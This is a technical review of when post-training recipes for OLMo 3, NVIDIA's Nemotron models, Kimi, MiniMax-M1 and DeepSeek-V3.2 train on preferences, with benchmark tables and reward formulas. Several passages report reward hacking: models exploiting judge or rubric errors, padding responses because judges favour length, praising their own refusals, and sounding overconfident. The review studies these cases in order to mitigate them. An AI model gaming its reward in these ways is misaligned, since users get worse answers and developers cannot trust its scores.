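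By the end of SFT, OLMo 3 has already copied many good solutions, so one more from Qwen3-32B may teach it little. A preference pair should help more because it adds a contrast. If the weak model's solution skips a check that the strong model's solution makes, DPO raises the probability of checking relative to skipping, whereas SFT would just copy the strong solution token by token. Ettinger and colleagues say that this preference training extends what the model can solve beyond what SFT alone achieves and prepares it for reinforcement learning.

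A model that can solve more problems at least occasionally has more to learn from, as people who favour preference training first predicted. In OLMo 3, the advantage is probably a wider or harder set of usable problems rather than fewer wasted updates. Lambert notes that its training, like DAPO, replaces groups that all pass or all fail, so an SFT model would get full batches too.

Ai2 also made OLMo 3 Instruct, which answers directly and whose preference stage did concern style. Ai2 added preference pairs from multi-turn conversations and adjusted response lengths in the data to encourage concise answers. Reinforcement learning then improved performance, and the model kept the brevity learned from DPO. A habit learned from preferences can therefore survive later training on other rewards, at least in a model without long reasoning and for a habit as simple as keeping answers short.

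### Judges enter the last stage

From Tülu 3 to OLMo 3, the last stage, reinforcement learning, changed more than the order of the stages. In Tülu 3, a program checked every response in that stage. OLMo 3 adds code and general chat to mathematics and instruction following, and a language model judges responses to chat prompts that have no checkable answer. Ai2's recipe still trains on comparisons before reinforcement learning, but it now uses judgements of quality during reinforcement learning too, alongside rule-checked rewards.

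Ai2 also dropped the KL penalty, which lets the model move further from the DPO checkpoint and makes it harder to tell how much of the preference stage's effect remains in the finished model. It removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation too. This makes particular sense with a judge, because the division would make small and possibly meaningless differences in its scores count as much as large ones.

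The preference stage takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues say a full set of DPO runs at different learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, so a single run used at most 1,152 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement learning runs for the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about five days. Ai2 then continued the best of them for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make OLMo 3.1 Think. Those 21 days used about 113,000 GPU-hours, at least 98 times as much as one DPO run.

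According to Data Phoenix, the extra three weeks added more than 5 points on AIME, 4 on the ZebraLogic logic puzzles and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. An early DPO stage evidently didn't stop the model from improving over a long training run. But a program can score all three tests, so the gains don't measure whether the model's chat quality fell.

Comparing OLMo 3.1 Think with Qwen3-32B, whose training ended with the preference reward, gives some idea of the overall result. The scores are from Ettinger and colleagues, who tested both models themselves.

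| | OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

The comparison shows that a recipe with DPO before reinforcement learning can match one with a late preference reward on competition mathematics. OLMo 3.1's worse result in the last row may not be due to putting preferences first, because OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3 have different base models, Qwen3 was trained on about six times as much text, and OLMo 3.1's last stage also included judge-scored chat prompts.

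Ai2 has since released SFT versions of a newer 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo Hybrid, for both reasoning and direct answers. SFT comes before both DPO and reinforcement learning, so these releases don't show the order of those two stages, and OLMo 3.1 remains the clearest account of Ai2's order for a reasoning model.

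## How do NVIDIA's recipes differ on when to train on preferences?

NVIDIA put preference training last in the reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron (May 2025), first for Nemotron-Cascade (December 2025), last again for Nemotron 3 Nano (also December 2025), and in the middle for Nemotron-Cascade 2 (March 2026). Much else changed between these recipes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the order. But NVIDIA tested Nemotron-Cascade after every stage, and on the one chat benchmark it used, more than three quarters of the gain from preference training remained after later training on mathematics and code.

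### Llama-Nemotron ends with preferences

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes three models, with 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters, that NVIDIA built from Meta's Llama 3 models. The two larger ones began as finished chat models, so Meta had already trained them on preferences. NVIDIA compressed these models to reduce the computation needed to run them, then retrained them. NVIDIA's own recipe consists of SFT, reasoning RL, instruction-following RL and a preference stage, but only the 253B model went through all four.

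The SFT data contained 33 million examples, about 97% of them mathematics or code and 0.12% chat. For reasoning RL, a generative judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and a program checked that the model had used its reasoning markers correctly. Each round used 1,152 responses, 16 for each of 72 prompts. NVIDIA trained until reasoning scores stopped improving, which took about 140,000 GPU-hours, but does not report the number of steps. It skipped this stage for the smaller models because early experiments suggested that these models learn more from imitating a strong teacher.

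Instruction-following RL came next for the two larger models. Each prompt contained one to ten detailed instructions, and a program checked whether the response followed them. The stage lasted fewer than 120 steps, with 128 prompts per step. NVIDIA found that it also improved reasoning scores.

The preference stage differed between the models:

| | 8B | 49B | 253B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Offline RPO | Online RPO | GRPO |
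| Steps | Two rounds of up to 400 | Two rounds of 500 | 30 |
| Batch size | 512 | 64 | 288 |
| KL coefficient | 0.03 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) is similar to DPO, but it uses the size of the gap between two responses' scores as well as which response is better. The online version scores new responses during training. For the 49B and 253B models, a 70-billion-parameter preference model scored responses to prompts from HelpSteer2, a set of human-annotated comparisons. The 8B model's two rounds had narrower aims. The first taught it to switch its reasoning on and off, and the second taught it to follow instructions.

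The scores below compare each model after SFT with its finished version, both with reasoning switched on. NVIDIA tested the 8B model on only half of the AIME 2025 problems.

| | 8B SFT | 8B final | 49B SFT | 49B final | 253B SFT | 253B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53.5 | 54.1 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.6 | 47.1 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 |
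| LiveCodeBench | – | 46.6 | 40.9 | 45.5 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| IF-Eval | 69.9 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 89.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 |
| ArenaHard | – | – | – | 88.3 | – | 87.0 |

The 49B model's AIME 2025 score rose by 10 points even though the model had no reasoning RL. NVIDIA found that the preference stage alone raised its ArenaHard score from 69.1 to 88.1 and improved every other benchmark except IF-Eval, although neither the prompts nor the preference model targeted mathematics or code. NVIDIA speculates that the stage helped the model make better use of skills it already had. Only a short instruction-following run separated this stage from SFT, so the results are weak evidence of how preference training affects a model that has just been through reasoning RL.

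Scores from just before the 253B model's preference stage could have answered that question, but *Llama-Nemotron* doesn't report them. The stage was also very small, at 30 steps. Those steps used 8,640 responses if the batch size counts responses, as it does in NVIDIA's description of reasoning RL, or 69,120 if it counts prompts with 8 responses each. Both figures are well below the upper limit of 204,800 responses for R1's last 400 steps.

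NVIDIA also found that training to improve IF-Eval scores could lower ArenaHard scores, and vice versa. For the 49B model, it merged the weights of different checkpoints and chose a version that balanced the two scores. It didn't do the same for the other models because the results were mixed.

### Nemotron-Cascade starts with preferences

Seven months later, another NVIDIA team moved preferences to the front. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained three models from Qwen3's 8B and 14B base models. Two of them always reason before answering, and the third, a "unified" 8B model, can also answer directly. After SFT, the team trained on one domain at a time, from the most general to the most specialized. These are the settings for the unified model:

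| Stage | Steps | Source of the reward | Longest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference RL | 800 | 72B preference model | 12K tokens |
| Instruction following | 2,300, then 800 | Program | 8K |
| Mathematics | 500 | Answer checker | 24K, rising to 40K |
| Code | 90 | Tests | 44K, rising to 48K |
| Software repair | 60 | Generative judge with a reference repair | 16K |

The main reason for this order is that the models were wordy and repetitive after SFT, and a response that hits the token limit before reaching an answer gets no credit. Models of this size left 15–20% of their AIME responses unfinished at a limit of 32K tokens. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems it finishes but finishes only 80% of them, for a score of 72%. If training raised the share it finishes to 95%, its score would rise to 85.5% even if its reasoning didn't improve. The real gain would be smaller, since unfinished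 problems tend to be the hard ones.

The team trained the preference model on 82,000 pairs. About 46,000 came from two human-annotated sets. The team generated others by having a strong model answer a slightly different question, then using its fluent but off-topic answer as the rejected response. For preference RL, the team reused prompts from these pairs because unfamiliar ones could make training unstable. It removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts because it trusted checkers more in those areas. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 points.

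This preference stage was long, whichever of its two reported batch sizes is correct. The batch size is 128 prompts in the text and 256 in the table of settings, so with 8 responses per prompt, 800 steps used either 819,200 or about 1.6 million responses. Even the smaller figure is more than the combined total of about 727,000 for the unified model's mathematics, code and software stages, although responses in those stages could be much longer.

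It is less clear that the *preferences* made the models concise. The preference model normally received only the text after the reasoning. If a response reached the 12K-token limit before its reasoning ended, the team sent the whole fragment to the preference model, which usually gave it a low score. This penalizes long reasoning regardless of what people prefer. A checker with the same limit might have had a similar effect. The first phase of mathematics training, for instance, cut the share of unfinished responses from 30–50% to about 15% in around 100 steps. Wang and colleagues don't report a run that separates the effect of the preferences from that of the length limit.

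### How much of the early preference training survived?

The unified model's scores after each stage were:

| | SFT | Preference RL | Instruction following | Mathematics | Code | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IF-Eval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
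| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

The finished model kept 89% of the ArenaHard gain from preference RL, while the 8B and 14B reasoning-only models kept 77% and 78%. In all three, instruction-following RL lowered the score more than mathematics RL did, and code training raised it slightly. The mathematics stage lowered the score by 0.9 to 2.3 points, but the drop should have been far larger if reasoning RL quickly erased earlier preference training.

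But many ArenaHard prompts involve code or mathematics, so better problem-solving could have hidden some loss of style. Later training was also fairly short, with the mathematics stage using 512,000 responses, about a tenth as many as R1-Zero used.

Most surprisingly, preference RL produced 10.5 of the 14.4 points that the unified model gained on LiveCodeBench, even though it contained no competitive programming prompts. Code RL added 4.1. The other two models showed the same pattern. Shorter reasoning probably explains part of this, since the number of reasoning tokens fell sharply as accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems.

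IF-Eval, which measures instruction following, fell by 20.7 points during preference RL. The team attributes this to overlapping prompts and to a preference model that rewarded qualities at odds with strict instructions. The next stage more than reversed this drop, but it also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, by 3.3 points. That erased nearly all of the MMLU-Pro gain from preference RL, and the score never fully recovered. Chance is unlikely to explain the decline, since the test has over 12,000 questions.

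Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the model trains on its own responses, so old behaviour persists as long as it still earns reward. They expect problems when two stages reward conflicting behaviour on similar prompts, and the drop in the IF-Eval score is consistent with this.

### Tests of the order and the preference stage

The team tried two other orders but gives no scores for either. Swapping preference RL with instruction-following RL gave "much worse results". An early version of the recipe trained on mathematics and code before preferences. The team abandoned that order after finding that a model with preference training started mathematics RL with higher scores and needed fewer steps. This finding doesn't show that training on preferences first produces a better finished model. The team also reports that five 8B checkpoints all reached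 about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps of mathematics RL, so the starting point may affect training time more than the final score.

Dropping the instruction-following stage before mathematics made little difference to the mathematics results.

For the reasoning-only models, preferences stayed in the reward during instruction-following RL:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the response obeys every instruction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

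Here $z$ is the preference score, measured in standard deviations from the average for that prompt, and σ is the logistic function. A response that follows the instructions but scores two standard deviations below average still earns 1.12, which is more than a response that ignores them can earn, however high its preference score. The extra term discourages replies that follow the instructions but are otherwise useless. For the unified model, the team instead trained instruction following only with reasoning switched off.

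The team also tested the effect of preference model size, starting from AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, an older model that had already been through mathematics and code RL. Preference training therefore came after reasoning training in this test. Training against a 72B preference model gave an AIME 2025 score about 3 points higher than training against a 7B one. The 7B preference model also led to longer responses, which raised ArenaHard scores much more than style-adjusted scores.

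Training against the 7B preference model tended to collapse. The best checkpoint came at step 350 with a basic KL penalty, and at step 950 after the team limited extreme rewards and changed how it averaged the loss. Compared with the best checkpoint without the reward limit, the best one with it scored higher on ArenaHard (50.8 against 48.7) but lower on the style-adjusted score (45.8 against 46.6) and AIME 2025 (51.2 against 53.2). The longer run seems to have improved style rather than substance, although differences this small could be noise. Training against the 72B model needed none of these precautions. The safe length of a preference stage therefore depends heavily on the preference model.

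### Nemotron 3 trains on many tasks at once

In the same month, NVIDIA published a recipe that takes nearly the opposite approach. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning on all its task environments at once, then a separate preference stage. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, calls this simultaneous training more stable and less prone to reward hacking than earlier staged approaches, which often weakened some abilities. Wang and colleagues, however, argue that mixing tasks with very different response lengths and checking times slows training and worsens results.

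Results from the next model support mixing. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports steady gains from training on 21 environments together, but severe losses on other benchmarks from training on only one. The two teams' findings may be compatible if some sequences of tasks interfere much more than others. In Nemotron-Cascade, training on mathematics raised most programming scores and training on code did little harm elsewhere, but a narrow environment with an unusual format might be more disruptive.

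Chat and safety were among those 21 environments. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also includes them in its unified stage, alongside mathematics, code, search and office work. Responses in that stage were limited to 48K tokens at first and 64K later. Training chat and mathematics in the same stage partly replaces the choice of which comes first with the choice of how much of each to include.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2 moves preferences to the middle

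By March 2026, the Cascade team had changed its own order. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, write that the best order is "not a universal constant" and depends on how a particular model behaves. Their model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token, and went through these stages after SFT:

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 180 |
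| Science questions, tool use and structured output | 70 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 |
| Preference RL | 25 |
| Long documents | 30 |
| Competitive programming | 22 |
| Software repair, without running the code | 40–50 |
| Software repair, running the code | – |

The team moved instruction-following training to the front because it tends to hurt chat quality, which a later preference stage can restore. Preference training had previously hurt instruction following, but the team found that its new preference stage had a negligible effect on it. Consistent with this, the model scored 83.1 on IFBench after the first stage and 82.9 at the end of training.

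Several changes could explain why preference RL no longer did such damage. NVIDIA replaced the preference model with a generative judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it had trained on human comparisons. The judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. NVIDIA also shortened the stage from 800 steps to 25, or 51,200 responses, and added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.03. It trained only with reasoning switched on, because including direct answers damaged instruction following too much to repair. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, an even split of the two modes had worked best.

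Preferences had already influenced the model before its own preference stage, because in the distillation stage it learned from three earlier checkpoints, one of which had gone through preference RL straight after SFT. Distillation raised the creative-writing score on ArenaHard from 40.6 to 71.0 in 52 steps, about as much as 160 steps of preference RL did from the same starting point.

The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint. Yang and colleagues explain that training on checkable rewards often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, shorter reasoning had been the main argument for training on preferences first. That argument is strongest when a model's reasoning is wordy and its token limit is tight. The new model had better SFT data and could use 131K tokens on AIME, twice the earlier limit, so it had less to gain from shorter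 reasoning.

### What changed besides the order

| | Llama-Nemotron 253B | Nemotron-Cascade 8B | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the preference stage | Last | First after SFT | Middle |
| Starting model | Compressed Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Nemotron 3 Nano base |
| Scorer | 70B preference model | 72B preference model | 235B generative judge |
| Steps | 30 | 800 | 25 |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | 0 | 0.03 |

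Any two of these recipes differ in more than order, and the papers also measure results differently. On IF-Eval, *Llama-Nemotron* reports the share of individual instructions that a model follows, while Wang and colleagues report the share of prompts where it follows every instruction. A response that follows three of four instructions scores 75% by the first method and zero by the second.

The two most similar recipes are those for Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2, which share a base model, preference data and a generative judge. Nemotron 3 Nano has its preference stage last, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 has it in the middle. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored higher on AIME 2025 (92.4 against 89.1), LiveCodeBench (87.2 against 68.3) and a newer version of ArenaHard (83.5 against 67.7). But its SFT data was different, and that alone may account for the lead in mathematics. A student distilled from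 its SFT checkpoint matched that checkpoint at about 92.0 on AIME 2025, so Nemotron-Cascade 2 was probably ahead of the finished Nemotron 3 Nano before any reinforcement learning.

These results are stronger evidence about the length of a preference stage than about its order. Nemotron-Cascade's preference stage used at least 16 times as many responses as its successor's, and scores for chat, mathematics and code all ended higher than they began. A preference stage can therefore be long without harming reasoning, at least when it comes early and has a strong preference model. The team reports no human ratings, so it is unclear whether users would have rated the responses as highly as ArenaHard's judge did.

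## Which recipes have no separate preference stage?

Kimi k1.5, Kimi K2, MiniMax-M1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have no separate preference stage. Moonshot AI used only problems with checkable answers in reinforcement learning for Kimi k1.5 (January 2025), and trained the model's successor, Kimi K2 (July 2025), on checkable and open-ended tasks together. MiniMax began reinforcement learning for M1 (June 2025) with checkable tasks and gradually added open-ended ones. DeepSeek merged reasoning, tool use and preferences into one stage for V3.2 (December 2025). DeepSeek and MiniMax mix tasks mainly to prevent forgetting, but none of the companies reports a run that compares mixing with separate stages.

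### Kimi k1.5 rewarded only correct answers

Kimi k1.5 came out in the same week as R1 and handles images as well as text. After ordinary SFT and a short round of SFT on long reasoning, Moonshot trained it with reinforcement learning on science, mathematics, code and general reasoning problems. The reward was 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kimi k1.5* how they excluded problems that a model could get right without solving them. They removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which reward lucky guesses, and proofs, which are hard to check automatically. They then had a model guess the answer to each remaining problem without reasoning, and dropped the problem if at least one of eight guesses was right. Random guessing alone would eliminate a four-option question about 90% of the time ($1-0.75^8$). DeepSeek, by contrast,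 kept 22,000 multiple-choice questions in R1's data.

Many programming-contest problems come without public tests, so Du and colleagues had k1.5 write programs to generate them. They produced 50 tests per problem and ran ten submissions known to be correct. They kept a test if at least seven of the ten submissions gave the same output, and added the problem to the training set if at least nine passed every remaining test. Of 1,000 sampled problems, 323 qualified. This procedure is good at catching tests that would reject correct programs but worse at catching tests that are too weak, because none of the ten submissions contains an error for a test to detect.

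Mathematics needed a learned grader, since a simple rule can't match equivalent answers such as $a^2-4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$. Du and colleagues trained two graders, each on about 800,000 examples, and gave both the problem, the reference answer and the model's response. One produced a single number and was right in about 84.4% of manual spot checks. The other wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and was right in 98.5%, so they used it for reinforcement learning. The gap in accuracy widens in training, which compares several responses to the same problem. If errors are independent, the less accurate grader marks a whole group of eight correctly 26% of the time, and the more accurate one 89%.

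The k1.5 graders, which Du and colleagues call reward models, were trained on labels of right and wrong to decide whether a response's answer matches the reference answer. The single-number version has the same design as a preference model, but a preference model learns which response people would like better and usually sees no reference answer. The k1.5 graders' scores should depend only on whether the answer is right, however charming, rude or badly written the response is. A model in training may still find ways to fool such a grader, but anyone can find the mistake by comparing the response with the reference answer, which is why the spot checks could produce an accuracy figure.

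Du and colleagues also describe a later stage that shortens responses, again without a preference model. They tried four methods:

- averaging the weights of a long-reasoning model and a shorter-answering one
- sampling eight responses and fine-tuning on the shortest correct one
- DPO, with the shortest correct response preferred over longer ones that were either wrong or correct but 1.5 times as long
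- more reinforcement learning, with a lower limit on length and a reward for brevity

The brevity reward compares a response of length $\ell$ with the shortest and longest responses to the same problem:

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

A correct response gets λ, and a wrong one gets the lower of λ and zero. With correct responses of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, the rewards are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A short wrong answer earns no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for stopping early without a solution. Reinforcement learning was the most token-efficient of the four methods. The resulting model scored 60.8 on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the full-length model scored 77.5. Moonshot thus expressed a preference for brief answers as a rule, much as DeepSeek did with its language-consistency reward.

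Du and colleagues describe no reinforcement learning against a preference model. Human preferences influenced k1.5 through SFT, where annotators ranked several responses to non-reasoning prompts and refined the best one into a training example. The published results include no comparison of chat responses by people or a judge, so it is unclear whether k1.5 was less pleasant to use as a result.

### How the mixed recipes score open-ended tasks

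For the other three models, the developers extended reinforcement learning to writing and conversation. They all score these tasks with generative judges, whereas DeepSeek used a preference model that outputs a single number for R1's helpfulness reward.

According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot used public and in-house preference data during SFT to train K2 to judge responses. In reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a general prompt, then acts as the critic, comparing them in pairs and ranking them. The critic uses general criteria, such as clarity and a natural conversational tone, and criteria that annotators wrote for particular kinds of prompt. To stop reward hacking, it also bans responses from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why they are good. The second ban would have covered the experiment by Liu and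 colleagues in which a model added notes praising its own refusals.

A fixed critic would gradually become outdated as K2's responses changed, so Moonshot keeps training the critic on K2's latest responses to checkable prompts, for which the correct verdict is available. This training is meant to make the critic a better judge of essays too. But checkable prompts contain no information about whether a story is dull. If K2 had started putting "galactic" into every story, as the model trained by Baldo and colleagues did, these updates would have done little to correct a critic that rewarded the word. Moonshot doesn't report how accurate the critic was, with or without the updates.

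Language models that act as judges also tend to favour their own writing, as *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. K2's critic compares K2's responses only with each other, so a bias that favoured them all equally would cancel out. But if the critic favoured the responses most typical of K2's style, the model's writing could become more uniform over time.

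*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a judge that compares responses with a fixed reference. Some general tasks have a known answer that can be worded in many ways, and the judge rates how well a response agrees with it on a five-grade scale. For open-ended tasks, MiniMax picked a reference response in advance through a tournament between candidates. The judge gives M1's response −1 if it is worse than the reference, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better. Instruction-following tasks also get a rule-checked reward.

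This three-way score has the useful side effect of capping the reward at 1. Once every response to a prompt beats the reference, they all get the same score, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing more from that prompt. A preference model's score has no such cap, so training can keep pushing it higher. Even with the cap, M1 can still beat the reference by exploiting a flaw in the judge.

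For V3.2, DeepSeek gave each general prompt its own rubric, and a generative judge scored the response against it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) doesn't report the judge's accuracy or explain who or what wrote the rubrics. Reasoning and tool-use tasks got a rule-checked reward for the outcome, a length penalty and the language-consistency reward used in R1.

V3.2's version of GRPO no longer divides rewards by their standard deviation, which matters when a judge's scores are close together. The advantage is just the reward minus the group's average. K2's algorithm, which Moonshot carried over from k1.5, doesn't include the division either. It minimizes

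$$\left(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2$$

for each response, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and τ controls how far the model may move in one round. The expression is zero when the response has become $e^{(r_i-\bar r)/\tau}$ times as likely. Take τ = 1 for illustration. If one of four responses is correct, its target is to become 2.12 times as likely. If a judge gives four responses 2.31, 2.30, 2.29 and 2.28, the best one's target is only 1.015 times. The original GRPO formula would have given near-ties like these almost as much influence as a correct answer. MiniMax kept the division, but its judge's coarse scores leave no room for tiny gaps on open-ended prompts.

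### How much of the training was open-ended?

| | Data for reinforcement learning | When open-ended tasks enter | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | No totals given | Never | No total given |
| Kimi K2 | No totals given | Together with checkable tasks | No total given |
| MiniMax-M1 | Mathematics 50K, logic 53K, programming 30K, software several thousand, general 25K | Gradually, after a start on checkable tasks | No total given |
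| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tool-use tasks 85K, no totals for the rest | Together with reasoning and tool use | "Thousands" |

General tasks make up about 15% of M1's data, and some of those have a known answer, so open-ended tasks make up less than that. Their share of the training itself could be quite different, because MiniMax changed the weighting of the tasks during the run and doesn't disclose the schedule.

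Without the schedule, it is hard to say how much M1's recipe differs from R1's. DeepSeek also began R1's second RL stage with rule-checked rewards and added general prompts only in the last 400 steps. M1 is a good example of mixing if MiniMax introduced general tasks early, but it is closer to R1 with a more gradual transition if they came near the end.

DeepSeek describes V3.2's tool-use tasks in much more detail than its general prompts. It lists 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 software repairs, 5,908 tasks that involve running code and 4,417 synthetic tasks such as planning a trip under a budget. DeepSeek also used the judge outside ordinary chat, with rubrics that scored search responses for helpfulness as well as accuracy. Readers therefore cannot work out what proportion of V3.2's rewards came from a judge.

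### The case for mixing

A single mixed stage leaves no later stage to overwrite what the model has learned. DeepSeek gives this as its reason for V3.2's merged stage, which it credits with balancing the domains and avoiding the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training. MiniMax makes the same argument and adds that M1 learns when to reason rigorously and answer more flexibly. A model trained in separate stages gets less practice at telling these situations apart.

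Mixing the two kinds of reward also makes it easy to keep a critic up to date, as Moonshot does. The critic's updates need fresh responses to checkable prompts, which a joint stage produces constantly. A late stage with only general prompts wouldn't produce them unless the developer added checkable prompts back in.

A developer that mixes both kinds of reward in one stage can still treat tasks differently. Moonshot sets a token limit for each type of task and penalizes responses that exceed it, so K2 can reason at length on hard problems without learning to give needlessly long answers in conversation. DeepSeek found that the best strength of the KL penalty varies by domain and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics, though it doesn't report the strengths it chose. A developer could therefore keep a strong penalty on judged prompts, where overoptimization is the main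 worry, and use a weak one or none on the rest.

Still, a mixture protects only the skills it contains. Moonshot evidently worried about this, because K2's joint training combines the rewards with ordinary imitation of hand-picked examples, which Moonshot says prevents forgetting and reduces overfitting to the tasks in the mixture. K2's results therefore can't show that mixing alone was enough.

K2 did well on both checkable problems and human preference. It scored 69.6 on AIME 2024, ahead of the other models in Moonshot's comparison, all tested without extended thinking. In July 2025, it ranked first among open models and fifth overall on Chatbot Arena, based on more than 3,000 votes. People cast these votes, so K2's ranking can't be explained by a judge model that shares its critic's preferences. A long joint stage can evidently produce a model that people like. But K2, like Tülu 3, isn't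 a long-reasoning model, so it is weaker evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

MiniMax's results come closer to a before-and-after comparison. It released a version of M1 trained with outputs of up to 40K tokens, then continued training towards 80K with a larger share of hard mathematics and programming. AIME 2024 rose from 83.3 to 86.0 and LiveCodeBench from 62.3 to 65.0. The score on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, stayed at 44.7. On a test of simulated customer service, M1's score rose slightly for airline customers and fell from 67.8 to 63.5 for retail customers. These results don't clearly show that the extra reasoning training eroded general ability. But MiniMax doesn't report how many general tasks remained in the mixture during this later training, so mixing them in may have had little to do with the stability.

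DeepSeek has weaker evidence for merging the stages. It compared the Chatbot Arena ratings of an experimental version of V3.2 and its predecessor, but the two models had the same post-training and differed in how they process long texts, so we can't learn anything about merging the stages from their similar ratings. In another experiment, DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning on synthetic tool-use tasks improved scores on unfamiliar tools, while training only on search and code did not. This supports training on a broad range of tasks, but the experiment didn't include chat.

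### The case against mixing

The main drawback is longer exposure to a learned reward. Suppose V3.2's stage lasted 3,000 steps and general prompts made up 15% of each batch, roughly their share of M1's data. The model would then get as much training from the learned reward as in 450 steps on general prompts alone. If 45% of the prompts in R1's last 400 steps were general, the equivalent would be 180 steps. These are guesses, and they assume equal batch sizes, but they show how a longer stage can involve more training on the learned reward even when general prompts make up a smaller share of it.

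Checkable tasks in the mixture offer only partial protection, because mathematics rewards discourage habits that make the model worse at mathematics but not those that only make its stories worse.

MiniMax's judges preferred longer responses to better concise ones, regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and this affected training. The bias is especially troublesome for a reasoning model because some problems need more tokens, so rising length looks like progress. MiniMax tried to remove the bias in advance by varying the length and quality of the judge's training data and adding examples designed to fool the judge. Such fixes often looked sufficient in offline tests but then failed during reinforcement learning.

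Throughout the run, MiniMax tracked whether M1's responses were getting longer and earning more reward without solving more tasks or reasoning in greater depth. When that happened, it immediately recalibrated the judge. It also clipped and normalized the rewards to limit the effect of extreme scores. MiniMax doesn't report how often it recalibrated the judge or how much longer the responses would have become otherwise, but its account is a good reason to keep checking a judge throughout a long run rather than only once.

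Rubrics don't remove the risk. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* cites work in which models exploited a rubric judge's errors and earned higher rewards without doing the task better. Its remedy is a judge that checks a model's claims against the record of its actions and the final state of its working environment. This could help with tasks like V3.2's software repairs, where a judge can inspect the files, but there is nothing comparable to inspect when the task is to write a poem.

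A rubric can also cause harm when the judge applies it faithfully. Moonshot warns that K2's critic may favour confident answers to ambiguous or subjective questions. The rules against self-assessment also discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the criteria reward a single clear recommendation. K2 may therefore sound more certain than it should. With joint training, a bias like this can develop throughout the run. Mathematics problems won't correct it, because a checker gives a correct answer the same reward whether it sounds confident or hesitant.

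Mixing also makes it harder to decide when to stop training. Chat quality might peak after 500 steps while mathematics is still improving at 3,000. Separate stages can each end at their own peak, but a developer with a single stage has to compromise on the stopping point or reduce the weight of general tasks partway through, which partly reintroduces the question of order. MiniMax's changing weights would allow such a reduction, but only if someone measures chat quality during the run.

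DeepSeek publishes no such measurements for V3.2. The benchmarks in its main results cover knowledge, mathematics, code, search and tool use, and none uses people or a judge to choose the better of two chat responses. If thousands of training steps with a judge made V3.2's writing worse, these scores would barely show it.

DeepSeek also trained a version without the general tasks, V3.2-Speciale, which had reinforcement learning only on reasoning data. It did better on every reasoning benchmark in DeepSeek's comparison. The table shows five of these benchmarks, with average output tokens in brackets. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

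| | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 (16K) | 96.0 (23K) |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5 (19K) | 99.2 (27K) |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 (7K) | 85.7 (16K) |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 (16K) | 88.7 (27K) |
| Codeforces rating | 2386 (42K) | 2701 (77K) |

These gaps do not isolate the effect of mixing, because DeepSeek also weakened the length penalty for Speciale and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs. Speciale used between 1.4 and 2.3 times as many tokens as V3.2 on these tests, and DeepSeek attributes V3.2's lower scores to its tighter limit on length. To measure the effect of the general tasks, DeepSeek would have needed a run on reasoning data alone with V3.2's original length penalty.

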